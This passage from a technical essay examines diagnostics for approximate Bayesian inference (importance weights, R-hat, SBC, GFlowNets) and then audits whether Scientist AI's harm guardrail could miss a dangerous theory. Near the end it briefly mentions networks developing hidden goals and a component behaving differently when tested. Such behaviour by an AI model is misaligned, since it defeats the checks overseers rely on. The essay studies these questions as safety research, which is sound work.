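| 1% | 0% | 10.5% |
| 0.01% | 37% | 0.1% |
| Almost none | 100% | – |

A network that puts 1 per cent of its probability at +5 is badly wrong, but 10,000 draws include about 100 from that mode, enough for the weights to restore its share to roughly 30 per cent. If the network puts only 0.01 per cent there, it can appear either perfect or nearly useless, depending on whether any draws happen to land in the mode. If none do, the estimated efficiency is 100 per cent.

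Yao and colleagues argue that in practice a missing mode in one parameter usually causes a large mismatch in the joint distribution, which k-hat can detect. They fitted a normal approximation to a cancer classification model with 7,129 features from 72 samples. The approximation missed a mode in at least one parameter, and k-hat was 9.8. But a normal approximation to such a posterior would be poor in many other ways, so the high k-hat isn't good evidence that missing modes alone would raise it.

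### What the normalizing constant would reveal

The average weight estimates the integral of the target density over the region that the network's draws cover, which in the example is 0.7 times the normalizing constant. Comparing this average with the true constant would reveal the missing 30 per cent, much as Dixit and Roy's diagnostic does for a trapped chain. Without the constant, the analyst can't tell this network from one that has found the whole posterior, because in both cases the weights are the same for every draw.

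An analyst could estimate the constant separately by averaging the likelihood over draws from the prior, which reach every mode the prior allows. If the prior is uniform from −10 to 10, 10,000 draws give the constant to within about 1.5 per cent, easily precise enough to expose the missing mode. With 15 independent parameters like this one, the same precision would take more than 200 billion draws. A better algorithm needs far fewer, but it might miss modes too.

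Simulated data can also reveal the problem. In 30 per cent of simulations that produce a posterior like this one, the true parameter lies near +5, where its weight would be enormous. Like SBC, this check would show that the network tends to miss modes, but not whether it has missed one for the real data.

### Corrected networks for gravitational waves

This method suits gravitational-wave astronomy because the likelihood can be computed, but only slowly. In *Swift sky localization of gravitational waves using deep learning seeded importance sampling* (2021), a network produced an approximate map of where a signal came from, and importance weights corrected the map. The correction was inefficient when the network's map was too crude.

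In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to all 15 parameters of a merger between two black holes. They drew 100,000 samples for each event from normalizing flows called DINGO. For a merger detected in October 2015, weighting the samples reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the MCMC result, averaged over the parameters, from 0.0090 to 0.0007. A second explicit sampler had an average divergence of 0.0011 from the same MCMC run.

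They then analysed 42 mergers with two models of the signal. The median efficiency was 10.9 per cent with one and 4.4 per cent with the other. Small errors in many parameters can produce efficiencies this low because their effects multiply. If 15 independent parameters each had a normal posterior and the network made every one 43 per cent too wide, the efficiency would be about 10 per cent. That would still give about 10,000 effective draws from 100,000.

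The weights also revealed that the network often returned the prior for the phase of the wave at a reference frequency, a kind of error that SBC on the parameters can miss. The error greatly reduced the efficiency, so Dax and colleagues drew the phase directly from the likelihood, which they evaluated at 5,001 points.

Efficiency was very low for some unusual data. It was about 0.001 per cent, or one effective draw in 100,000, for a burst of detector noise without any signal, and about 0.01 per cent for data deliberately altered to mislead the network. Two real events had efficiencies of 0.4 per cent or less with both signal models. One may have been a noise fluctuation. The data for the other contained a detector glitch and may not have fitted either model.

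Low efficiency shows that the network's approximation differs from the stated model's posterior, whatever the cause. Like other checks on the computation, efficiency doesn't show that the model is right, however high it is.

Dax and colleagues argue that the training objective protects their networks from missing modes. The penalty is infinite if a network gives zero density to any region where the posterior has some probability, but a tiny positive density is enough to avoid this. In the two-mode example, a network that put 0.01 per cent at +5 would have an extra penalty of about 2.15 on that dataset. If only one training dataset in 1,000 had such a posterior, this would add 0.002 to the average penalty, so training might do little to correct it. Dax and colleagues' own networks occasionally had tails too thin to give a reliable normalizing constant from a few draws.

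They also compared the network's estimate of the normalizing constant with one from nested sampling, an explicit method designed to compute it. If the network missed some of the probability, its estimate would be too low.

| Merger detected in | Log constant, weighted network | Log constant, nested sampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | −15831.87 ± 0.01 | −15831.78 ± 0.10 | 0.09 |
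| October 2015 | −16412.88 ± 0.01 | −16412.73 ± 0.09 | 0.15 |

Both network estimates are lower than the nested sampling estimates, but the differences are small enough to be noise in the nested sampling. If missing probability explained the whole difference, the networks would have missed 9 and 14 per cent of the two posteriors. This comparison would probably have shown a missing 30 per cent, which would lower the logarithm of the estimate by 0.36, more than three standard errors, but it could not have shown a missing 5 per cent, which would lower it by only 0.05.

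As a further test, Dax and colleagues fitted a new normalizing flow to a million nested-sampling draws for the October event and weighted draws from that flow. The result was −16412.89 ± 0.01, almost identical to DINGO's. The agreement makes a large missing mode less likely, although they acknowledge that the test isn't fully independent. Importance weights can therefore also check an explicit sampler, if one first fits a density to its draws.

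Later work has continued in this direction. *BilbyFlow* (2026) is a user-friendly package for training networks to infer the parameters of gravitational-wave sources.

### A workflow that escalates doubtful answers

Li and colleagues run several checks in sequence so that most datasets never need MCMC. Before applying a network to real data, they test it with SBC and check how well it recovers the true parameters of simulated datasets. Each real dataset then goes through up to three steps.

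The first step tests whether the dataset is an outlier. The program reduces the dataset to a few summary numbers and computes their Mahalanobis distance from the training average, a measure that accounts for how the summaries vary together. If this distance is at or below the 95th percentile of the training distances, the program accepts the network's draws unchanged. Otherwise, the second step applies Pareto-smoothed weights to 2,000 draws and accepts the result if k-hat is at most 0.7. If k-hat is higher, the third step runs 2,048 short MCMC chains starting from the network's draws and accepts the result if nested R-hat, the version of R-hat for many short chains, is below 1.01.

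The approach was tested on four problems. The first model describes extreme values, and its test data came from a prior twice as wide as the training prior, so many datasets were outliers by design. The second predicts yes-or-no outcomes in simulated data. The third describes how well mice detect visual stimuli, and the fourth how quickly people make decisions in an online test.

| Problem | Datasets | Accepted at step 1 | Accepted at step 2 | Accepted at step 3 | Unresolved |
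|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 |

The network's unweighted draws were the final answer for 30,753 of the 34,526 datasets, or 89 per cent. None of these answers was checked directly for accuracy. The outlier test uses only the data, so it would give the same result if the network returned the prior, left out a mode or produced random numbers. The earlier tests on simulated data should catch such faults when they are common, but not when they affect only a few datasets.

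Li and colleagues compared up to 100 answers of each type with reference draws from long MCMC runs. They measured how much the distributions of individual parameters overlapped and how far apart the joint distributions were. On the problems with real outliers, the answers that the first step rejected were clearly worse than those it accepted. The weighted answers from the second step were nearly as accurate as MCMC. The answers that the first step accepted were less accurate than the weighted ones, but still good for most datasets.

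Some accepted answers were poor even though their datasets were close to the training average. For the yes-or-no model, where all the test data came from the training distribution, greater distance didn't go with greater error. The test rejected about 5 per cent of those datasets, as designed, and the rejected answers were generally good. Raising the rejection rate as high as 50 per cent usually improved the accepted answers, but only modestly.

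A sample of 100 is also too small to detect rare failures reliably. If 1 per cent of the answers accepted at the first step were seriously wrong, that would be about 300 answers across the four problems, but a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 37 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues recommend sending every dataset through the second step when accuracy is critical. This checks each answer on its own data but requires evaluating the likelihood at each draw. An answer that misses a mode entirely could still pass both steps.

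### Chains that start from a network's draws

Starting chains from a network's draws can shorten the warm-up, because even an inaccurate network often places them near the posterior. Li and colleagues found shorter warm-ups for the extreme-value and decision models, and little difference or mixed results for the others. But R-hat and nested R-hat work best when the starting points are much more widely spread than the posterior, and a network's draws are only as spread out as its approximation of the posterior.

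In the example with modes at −5 and +5, suppose that chains practically never cross between the modes. The workflow groups its chains into 16 superchains, and the chains in each superchain share a starting point. If the network draws only near −5, all 16 superchains start there, and nested R-hat indicates convergence even though the result leaves out 30 per cent of the posterior. If the network puts 1 per cent of its probability at +5, there is still an 85 per cent chance that all 16 start near −5. If it puts 10 per cent there, the chance is 19 per cent.

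If the starting points do include both modes, nested R-hat stays high and the workflow leaves the dataset unresolved. Whether they include both depends on the chance selection of 16 points, even though the second step has already weighted 2,000 draws. If the network puts 1 per cent at +5, about 20 of those draws are in that mode, with weights roughly 40 times as large as the rest. Choosing starting points according to the weights would therefore usually include both modes. Li and colleagues tested weighted starting points and found no clear benefit, but they measured how quickly the chains converged, not whether the chains missed modes.

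An overconfident network can also be a problem when there is only one mode, because chains that start too close together can pass the nested R-hat check while still biased.

Running the chains for longer removes this bias but does not help with a mode they can't reach. Starting some of the superchains from the prior would restore part of the protection, though those chains would need a longer warm-up.

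### Networks inside the chain

In the workflow above, a network affects only where the chains start, and each later step uses the target density. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) instead uses networks for some of the steps. Its method, SABI, divides a model's unknowns into blocks and trains a network to draw one block given the data and the current values of the others. The chain alternates between network draws and ordinary MCMC updates, and one full round of updates is called a sweep.

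The approach is useful for models with thousands of related unknowns, because each network has to learn only a small part of the posterior. But SABI accepts every draw from the network without comparing it with the target density. If the network is wrong, the chain generally converges to a distribution other than the posterior. Stevenson and colleagues state that longer chains don't eliminate this error.

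A small error in one update can become a large error in the result. Suppose that two unknowns, θ and φ, each have a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.95. A chain draws φ exactly, but its network draws θ values that are on average 0.05 too high. The next φ is then too high by 0.95 × 0.05, which raises the next θ, and so on. The errors add up to

0.05 / (1 − 0.95²) = 0.51

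The mean of θ is therefore half a standard deviation too high. The influence of the starting point falls by about 10 per cent per sweep, so chains started far apart soon settle around this wrong mean, and R-hat approaches 1.

Stevenson and colleagues proved a more extreme result. For any tolerance, however small, there is a posterior for which the network's average error is below the tolerance but the chain's long-run distribution is almost completely wrong. Their example has two unknowns, θ and φ, which can each be 0 or 1. The network draws θ, and the chain draws φ exactly. In one version, φ = 1 has a posterior probability of only 2 per cent. The network is exact when φ is 0. When φ is 1, θ should be equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the network returns 1 with probability 0.9999. The exact update then almost always returns φ = 1 again.

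The chain moves to φ = 1 about once every 100 sweeps and leaves it about once every 5,000. It therefore spends 98 per cent of its time at φ = 1, when it should spend 2 per cent there. The network's average error is small because the average is taken over the exact posterior, under which φ is rarely 1. If the chains run long enough, they all give the same figure of 98 per cent.

They also derived a bound on how fast errors can build up. If D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the network updates in one sweep, averaged over the posterior, then a chain that starts from the exact posterior is within √(tD/2) of it in total variation distance after t sweeps. With D = 0.001, the bound is 0.22 after 100 sweeps and reaches the uninformative value of 1 after 2,000. The guarantee therefore weakens as the run gets longer, unlike an ordinary sampler's, which improves.

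In practice the errors were often much smaller. One test fitted a model with 21,757 unknowns to mathematics scores from 256,416 pupils in 10,820 schools. A classifier told SABI's draws of the nine main parameters from those of an exact sampler with 51 per cent accuracy, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its accuracy rose to 76 per cent when the draws also included the values for individual schools and countries.

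A second test modelled bicycle hire at 200 stations in New York. The means of the main parameters were within 0.26 posterior standard deviations of Stan's. But when the classifier was also given the parameters for each station and week, it distinguished the two sets of draws perfectly. Stevenson and colleagues attribute this to a small but consistent bias in the parameters that control how variable the hourly counts are.

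They don't report a case in which a wrong answer passed the R-hat check, although the examples above show that one could. In their two largest applications to real data, the highest R-hat values were 1.088 and 1.037, so neither run met the 1.01 threshold.

### Correcting the bias with an acceptance step

The Metropolis-Hastings rule can remove the bias from a network's updates. The program treats the network's draw θ′ as a proposal and accepts it with probability

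min[1, w(θ′)/w(θ)]

where w is the importance weight, computed with the other blocks fixed at their current values. This is the usual acceptance formula for a proposal that doesn't depend on the current position of the block, so each update leaves the posterior unchanged. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, the chain would accept about 91 per cent of the network's proposals, and its long-run mean would be correct.

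The correction guarantees the right answer only in the limit of infinitely many sweeps, and a poor network can make the chain converge very slowly. In the example where the unknowns are 0 or 1, the corrected chain enters the state θ = φ = 1 about once in 500,000 sweeps and then stays there for about 5,000. Over the long run it spends the correct share of sweeps in that state, about 1 per cent, but a run of 10,000 sweeps would usually miss it.

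Missing modes cause the same difficulty when a network proposes values for the whole posterior at once. If the network puts 1 per cent of its probability near +5 and the posterior puts 30 per cent there, a chain at −5 moves to +5 after about 100 steps on average and stays there for about 43, which gives the right proportion. If the network almost never proposes a value near +5, the chain stays near −5, accepts nearly every proposal and appears to mix perfectly.

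The acceptance step also needs the target density for each block. SABI avoids computing this density so that it can handle models without a usable likelihood. For such models, Stevenson and colleagues suggest basing the correction on a reference posterior from another trained network. The chain would then converge to that reference posterior, including any errors in it.

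## Auditing a posterior over theories

The unknowns in the examples so far have mostly been numbers, such as a throwing angle or the mass of a star, but in Scientist AI the unknown would be a theory of how some part of the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed this design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a safer alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. They chose neural networks over MCMC, so any difference in how well the two can be checked matters for safety.

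### How a missing theory changes a safety decision

In this design, a world model draws theories about causes and effects from an approximate posterior. An inference machine answers questions by averaging the answers that follow from each theory, with more weight on more probable theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer than another has 1/1,024 of its prior probability and has to fit the data better to become equally probable.

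The system can serve as a guardrail that blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. As an invented example, suppose three theories fit the data and the threshold is 2 per cent.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The average probability of harm is 5.8 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the action. If the world model never finds theory C, the average over A and B is 1.4 per cent, and the guardrail allows it. A missing mode with 5 per cent of the probability is hard to detect with any of the earlier checks, but here it reverses the decision.

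A more cautious rule doesn't solve the problem. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then pick the theory with the highest product. They proved that, given enough independent observations, the probability of harm under this theory is at least as high as under the true one. In the example, the rule picks C and gives a bound of 90 per cent, but without C it picks B and the bound falls to 2 per cent. The proof assumes that the true theory has some prior probability and that the posterior is exact. They list imperfect estimates of these probabilities among the open problems.

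### The case against MCMC

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues reject MCMC because it can be very slow and inaccurate, especially when chains have to move between modes. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, say that sampling all the modes can take exponentially longer, and that improved samplers for high-dimensional problems don't work on complex objects such as graphs and sequences. The last claim is too sweeping for MCMC in general, since some graph samplers do jump between modes, for example by reversing an arrow, although someone has to design those jumps for each kind of object.

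A sampler's slowness matters more for the inference machine than for the world model. The world model's posterior over theories depends on the data, not on the question, so a sampler could run for months and store the theories it found. Working out what each theory implies about a proposed action is a separate inference problem, which a guardrail would have to solve for every action.

The proposed alternative for sampling theories is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds an object in steps. For example, it can build a causal graph by starting with unconnected variables and adding one arrow at a time until it stops. Training aims to make the probability of each finished object x proportional to a reward R(x). If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, a network that achieves this samples from the posterior.

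One common training method, which da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026), in *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, describe, tries to satisfy this equation for every path that leads to a finished object:

Z × P(path) = R(x) × B(path | x)

The network is trained to satisfy Z × P(path) = R(x) × B(path | x) for every path that ends at an object x. P is the probability that the network follows the path, R(x) is the unnormalized posterior, B divides the credit for x among the paths that lead to it, and Z is a learned number. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides. If the equation holds for every path, summing over the paths to x gives Z × P(x) = R(x), because the values of B for each object add up to one. Z is then the normalizing constant, and the network samples the exact posterior.

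Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues argue in *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) that such a network avoids the difficulty of moving between modes because it builds each object from scratch. It can also use the modes it has visited to learn where others are likely to be. Suppose a theory consists of 20 yes-or-no choices and is good only if the last ten repeat the first ten. About a million theories are possible, and 1,024 of them are good. A network that has visited a few dozen good theories might learn the repetition and then produce others it has never visited. A chain that changes one choice at a time would have to pass through a bad theory to get from one good theory to another.

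If the 1,024 good theories were scattered at random, the network would have no pattern to learn, and each new guess would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of being good. Bengio and colleagues concede that training would be just as intractable as MCMC if the modes had no structure from which the network could generalize.

Whether theories of the world have enough structure is an empirical question. Scientists often reuse mechanisms from one field in another, which is encouraging, but the theory that matters most may be unlike any the network has seen. Results on much simpler problems are mixed. According to da Silva and colleagues, GFlowNets explore poorly, train slowly and often fail on simple distributions with several modes.

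One test used 256 positions in a row, with peaks at positions 3 and 254. The network started at position 1 and at each step either moved forward by one or stopped. A network that stopped half the time would reach the far peak about once in 10⁷⁶ attempts. The ordinary GFlowNet needed more than three times as many training steps as a network trained to sample three ranges of the row separately. Dividing the space this way works well on a row of numbers, but it is less obvious how to divide a space of theories so that the unknown good ones are easy to reach.

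### What zero training loss guarantees

Bengio and colleagues base their main guarantee on the training objective. If the loss is exactly zero, the network gives the correct conditional probabilities, and they expect its estimates to approach those probabilities as computing power increases. The network trains on the system's own simulations, so the supply of real data doesn't limit how closely it can match the posterior.

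The guarantee requires zero loss on every possible theory, but developers can measure the loss only on the theories they try. In the thrown-ball example, each angle has a single path, so the equation reduces to Z × P(θ) = R(θ), where R is the target density. Suppose training has visited only 25° and 45°, whose target densities are 0.060 and 0.005. A network with Z = 0.065 that gives these angles probabilities of 0.923 and 0.077 has zero loss at both, yet it gives no probability to 65°, which has 38 per cent of the posterior. Importance weights at the two visited angles would not reveal the omission either, because the loss here is the square of log(w/Z), where w is the importance weight.

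Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their 2025 proposal. They compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. A searcher can use the mountains already found to guess where others might be, but can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot. They suggest giving the system every existing human theory to evaluate. The system then wouldn't overlook a theory that somebody has already proposed, but it could still miss one that nobody has thought of.

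Another suggestion is to estimate the network's error and set a stricter threshold when the error may be large. This is sensible for small errors around theories the network has found, but it protects less against a missing theory. An error estimate based on the known theories may be small even when an unknown theory would change the answer completely.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a later, more formal version of the argument, but they assume the convergence that an audit would need to establish. They require a training objective that only the exact posterior minimizes, and they assume that the network approaches this posterior on the questions it will receive in use. From this they prove that confident mistakes become rare, such as giving a harm less than a 5 per cent chance when its posterior probability is above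 10 per cent. Some questions may still get overconfident answers after any finite amount of training, and they leave measuring the error from limited computation to future work.

The 2026 paper mainly addresses a different danger, that the network might develop hidden goals. It argues that causing serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, which training is unlikely to produce by accident. LawZero, the organization developing Scientist AI, says the argument doesn't by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

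However, a missing theory could cause many mistakes at once. If theory C were missing, the system would underestimate the risk of every action that is dangerous only under C, so these errors would all be in the same direction even if the system had no hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues account for ordinary approximation errors, but they rely on dangerous patterns of error being rare among networks with a given training loss, which they argue for but do not measure.

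### Comparing chains of theories

R-hat is calculated from one number per draw, so it can't be applied directly when each draw is a theory. *The Traceplot Thickens* (Duttweiler, Klus et al., 2024) studies this problem for graphs that show which variables directly influence which others. A graph with 15 variables has 210 possible arrows, each either present or absent. An analyst could compute R-hat for each arrow, but an arrow that never appears has no variance, so its R-hat is undefined. R-hat values for single arrows also provide little information about whether a chain has moved between different graphs.

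Another option is to track how well each graph fits the data. This fails when different modes fit about equally well, which is common with causal theories. If two variables rise and fall together, the data may fit "A causes B" as well as "B causes A", but only under the first would changing A also change B. A guardrail must account for this difference because it has to predict the effects of actions.

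Duttweiler and colleagues instead define a distance between draws, use it to place every draw on a line, and compute R-hat and effective sample size from the positions. The distance between two graphs can be the number of arrows that differ. The simplest method places each draw by its distance from a reference graph. A slower method orders all the draws by repeatedly moving to the nearest one not yet visited. They applied the slower method to five chains of 1,000 draws on the 15-variable problem. The plot showed chains stuck on single graphs for long periods, and one chain seemed to be in a different region from the rest.

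The simpler method can hide such a failure. If the reference graph has no arrows, each draw's position is its number of arrows. Two chains stuck on completely different graphs with 20 arrows each would then have the same position and appear to agree.

The distance should also reflect how the sampler moves. In another test, a distribution had three equal modes at −3, 0 and 3, and the sampler proposed either a small step or a jump to the negative of its current position. Chains moved easily between −3 and 3 but almost never reached 0. Ordinary R-hat was 1.01 and the effective sample size was 6,237, although the middle mode had only a seventh of the draws instead of a third. R-hat missed this because the chains that alternated between −3 and 3 had the same mean as the chain stuck at 0. With a distance based on how readily the sampler moves between two points, R-hat was 2.84. Folded R-hat should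 also detect this failure, because the chain at 0 has a much smaller spread, so the test is only modest evidence for the new distance. The stronger case for the method is graphs, where folding requires first turning each graph into a number.

Theories written in ordinary language or computer code are harder still to compare. Two programs can look very different yet describe the same mechanism, and changing one word can reverse a theory's meaning. Bengio and colleagues note that their system would have to learn which programs are equivalent. If that learned measure of equivalence were used to calculate the distance between theories, an error in it could make chains appear to agree when they don't.

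An auditor could avoid defining a distance by computing the probability of harm under each sampled theory and applying R-hat to that number. This tests the quantity the guardrail uses, but only for one action at a time. In the earlier example, chains that all missed theory C would also all give the action a low probability of harm. Duttweiler and colleagues likewise state that their diagnostics can show poor mixing but can't prove that a sampler is mixing well.

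### Simulating worlds to test the inference

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) could detect a theory that all the chains or networks miss. Each simulated dataset would come from a known theory, and the ranks could again use the probability of harm for some action. Scientist AI's world model is meant to generate simulated data, so part of what SBC needs would already exist.

The simulated theories would have to come from the prior, though. Bengio and colleagues plan to train the inference machine on simulations from the learned posterior. Tests on those simulations would resemble posterior SBC, which passes a method that consistently leaves out the same mode. If the world model never produces theory C, C is never the true theory in a test, so the tests would not detect that it is missing.

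Drawing from the prior creates a different problem, because a prior that favours short theories may produce mostly trivial ones. If half its draws are one bit long, a quarter two bits, and so on, only about one in a million will be longer than 20 bits. The test could then show that the system works well on very simple worlds but provide hardly any evidence about worlds like ours.

The networks in the earlier sections return the posterior for a new dataset in one pass, which makes SBC fast. The network in the 2026 design learns the posterior for a single fixed dataset and amortizes over questions about it, so a full SBC test would require training a new network on each simulated dataset. In the example with two equal modes, ten simulations were usually enough to expose the trapped sampler. Here, ten simulations would mean ten training runs, which would take a very large amount of compute for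 a system with broad knowledge of the world. A sampler would also need a new run for each dataset, so the network no longer has a speed advantage in SBC.

Full tests are more realistic on small problems. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have so far used these methods only on specialized theories short enough for relatively small networks. With five variables, there are 29,281 possible causal graphs without loops, so a computer can calculate the exact posterior by checking them all. With 15 variables, there are about 2 × 10⁴¹. For GFlowNets that learn causal graphs, da Silva and colleagues note that they could measure the accuracy of the whole distribution only with very few variables. For larger cases, they used an artificial distribution with known probabilities for each arrow. Success on such tests shows that the method can work, but some errors may appear only at a larger scale.

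### When a network estimates the likelihood

Importance weights and MCMC both need the likelihood. A broad theory leaves many details unstated, so calculating its likelihood means summing probabilities over an enormous number of possibilities. Bengio and colleagues expect that the inference machine may have to estimate the likelihood. An auditor would then be checking the network against a target density that depends partly on the network's own estimates.

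Suppose two theories are equally probable given the data. One implies a 20 per cent chance of harm and the other none, so the correct average chance of harm is 10 per cent. If the network underestimates the likelihood of the dangerous theory by a factor of 20, that theory's computed probability falls from 50 to 4.8 per cent, and the estimated chance of harm falls to just under 1 per cent.

The checks that use this likelihood would all miss the error. A world model trained to match the faulty target would have equal importance weights, so its efficiency would be 100 per cent. Chains using the same likelihood would also converge to 4.8 per cent, and R-hat would be close to 1.

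Small errors can have large effects because a likelihood multiplies the probabilities of many observations. If the network underestimates the probability of each observation by 0.1 per cent under one theory but not under another, the first theory's likelihood will be too low by a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000 observations.

The errors may also favour some kinds of theory over others. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to underestimate the likelihood of detailed theories that require a lot of computation. They see this as useful because the system would then use chemistry for large molecules instead of intractable equations from quantum physics. But it is still an error relative to the exact posterior, and it could cause the system to miss a danger that only a detailed theory predicts.

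The 2026 design has a similar dependence on its main network, the Predictor. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that may help answer a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. Replacing the Explainer with a sampler might improve the selection of statements, but their probabilities would still come from the Predictor. Training penalizes probabilities that are inconsistent with one another, which makes some errors harder to sustain, but consistent probabilities can still be wrong, just as a sampler can be exact for the wrong prior.

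To find an error in the likelihood, an auditor needs a calculation that doesn't rely on the network. For a small theory, a program can sum over every possibility. For a larger one, annealed importance sampling can give an independent estimate, though it may be slow or inaccurate. SBC can also reveal the error because its simulated data come directly from the theory, but it has the drawbacks described above.

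### What a sampler would add

A sampler's written procedure is short enough for a person to read, and an auditor can rerun it starting from a different theory. These advantages are smaller here than in the thrown-ball example. If the procedure calls a large neural network for every likelihood, reading it doesn't show whether the likelihoods are right, and rerunning it with the same network repeats that network's errors.

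The sampler's diagnostics are weakest on this kind of posterior too. Good theories may be separated by many bad ones, every summary used to compare chains can hide some disagreement between them, and chains that start from familiar theories may never leave them. A GFlowNet may find more theories if it learns the right pattern, but a low training loss doesn't show that it has found them all. All these checks were designed to find accidental errors, not a component that behaves differently when tested.

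The most useful extra evidence would come from theories that neither method found by itself. An auditor could collect them from human experts or separately trained networks, then calculate the target density of each. If the world model gives almost no probability to a theory with a high target density, it has missed that theory. Developers could also withhold some known theories during training and count how many the system rediscovers. Rediscovering most of them would be encouraging, but weaker evidence about theories unlike any that people have proposed. Both tests would need a reliable likelihood.
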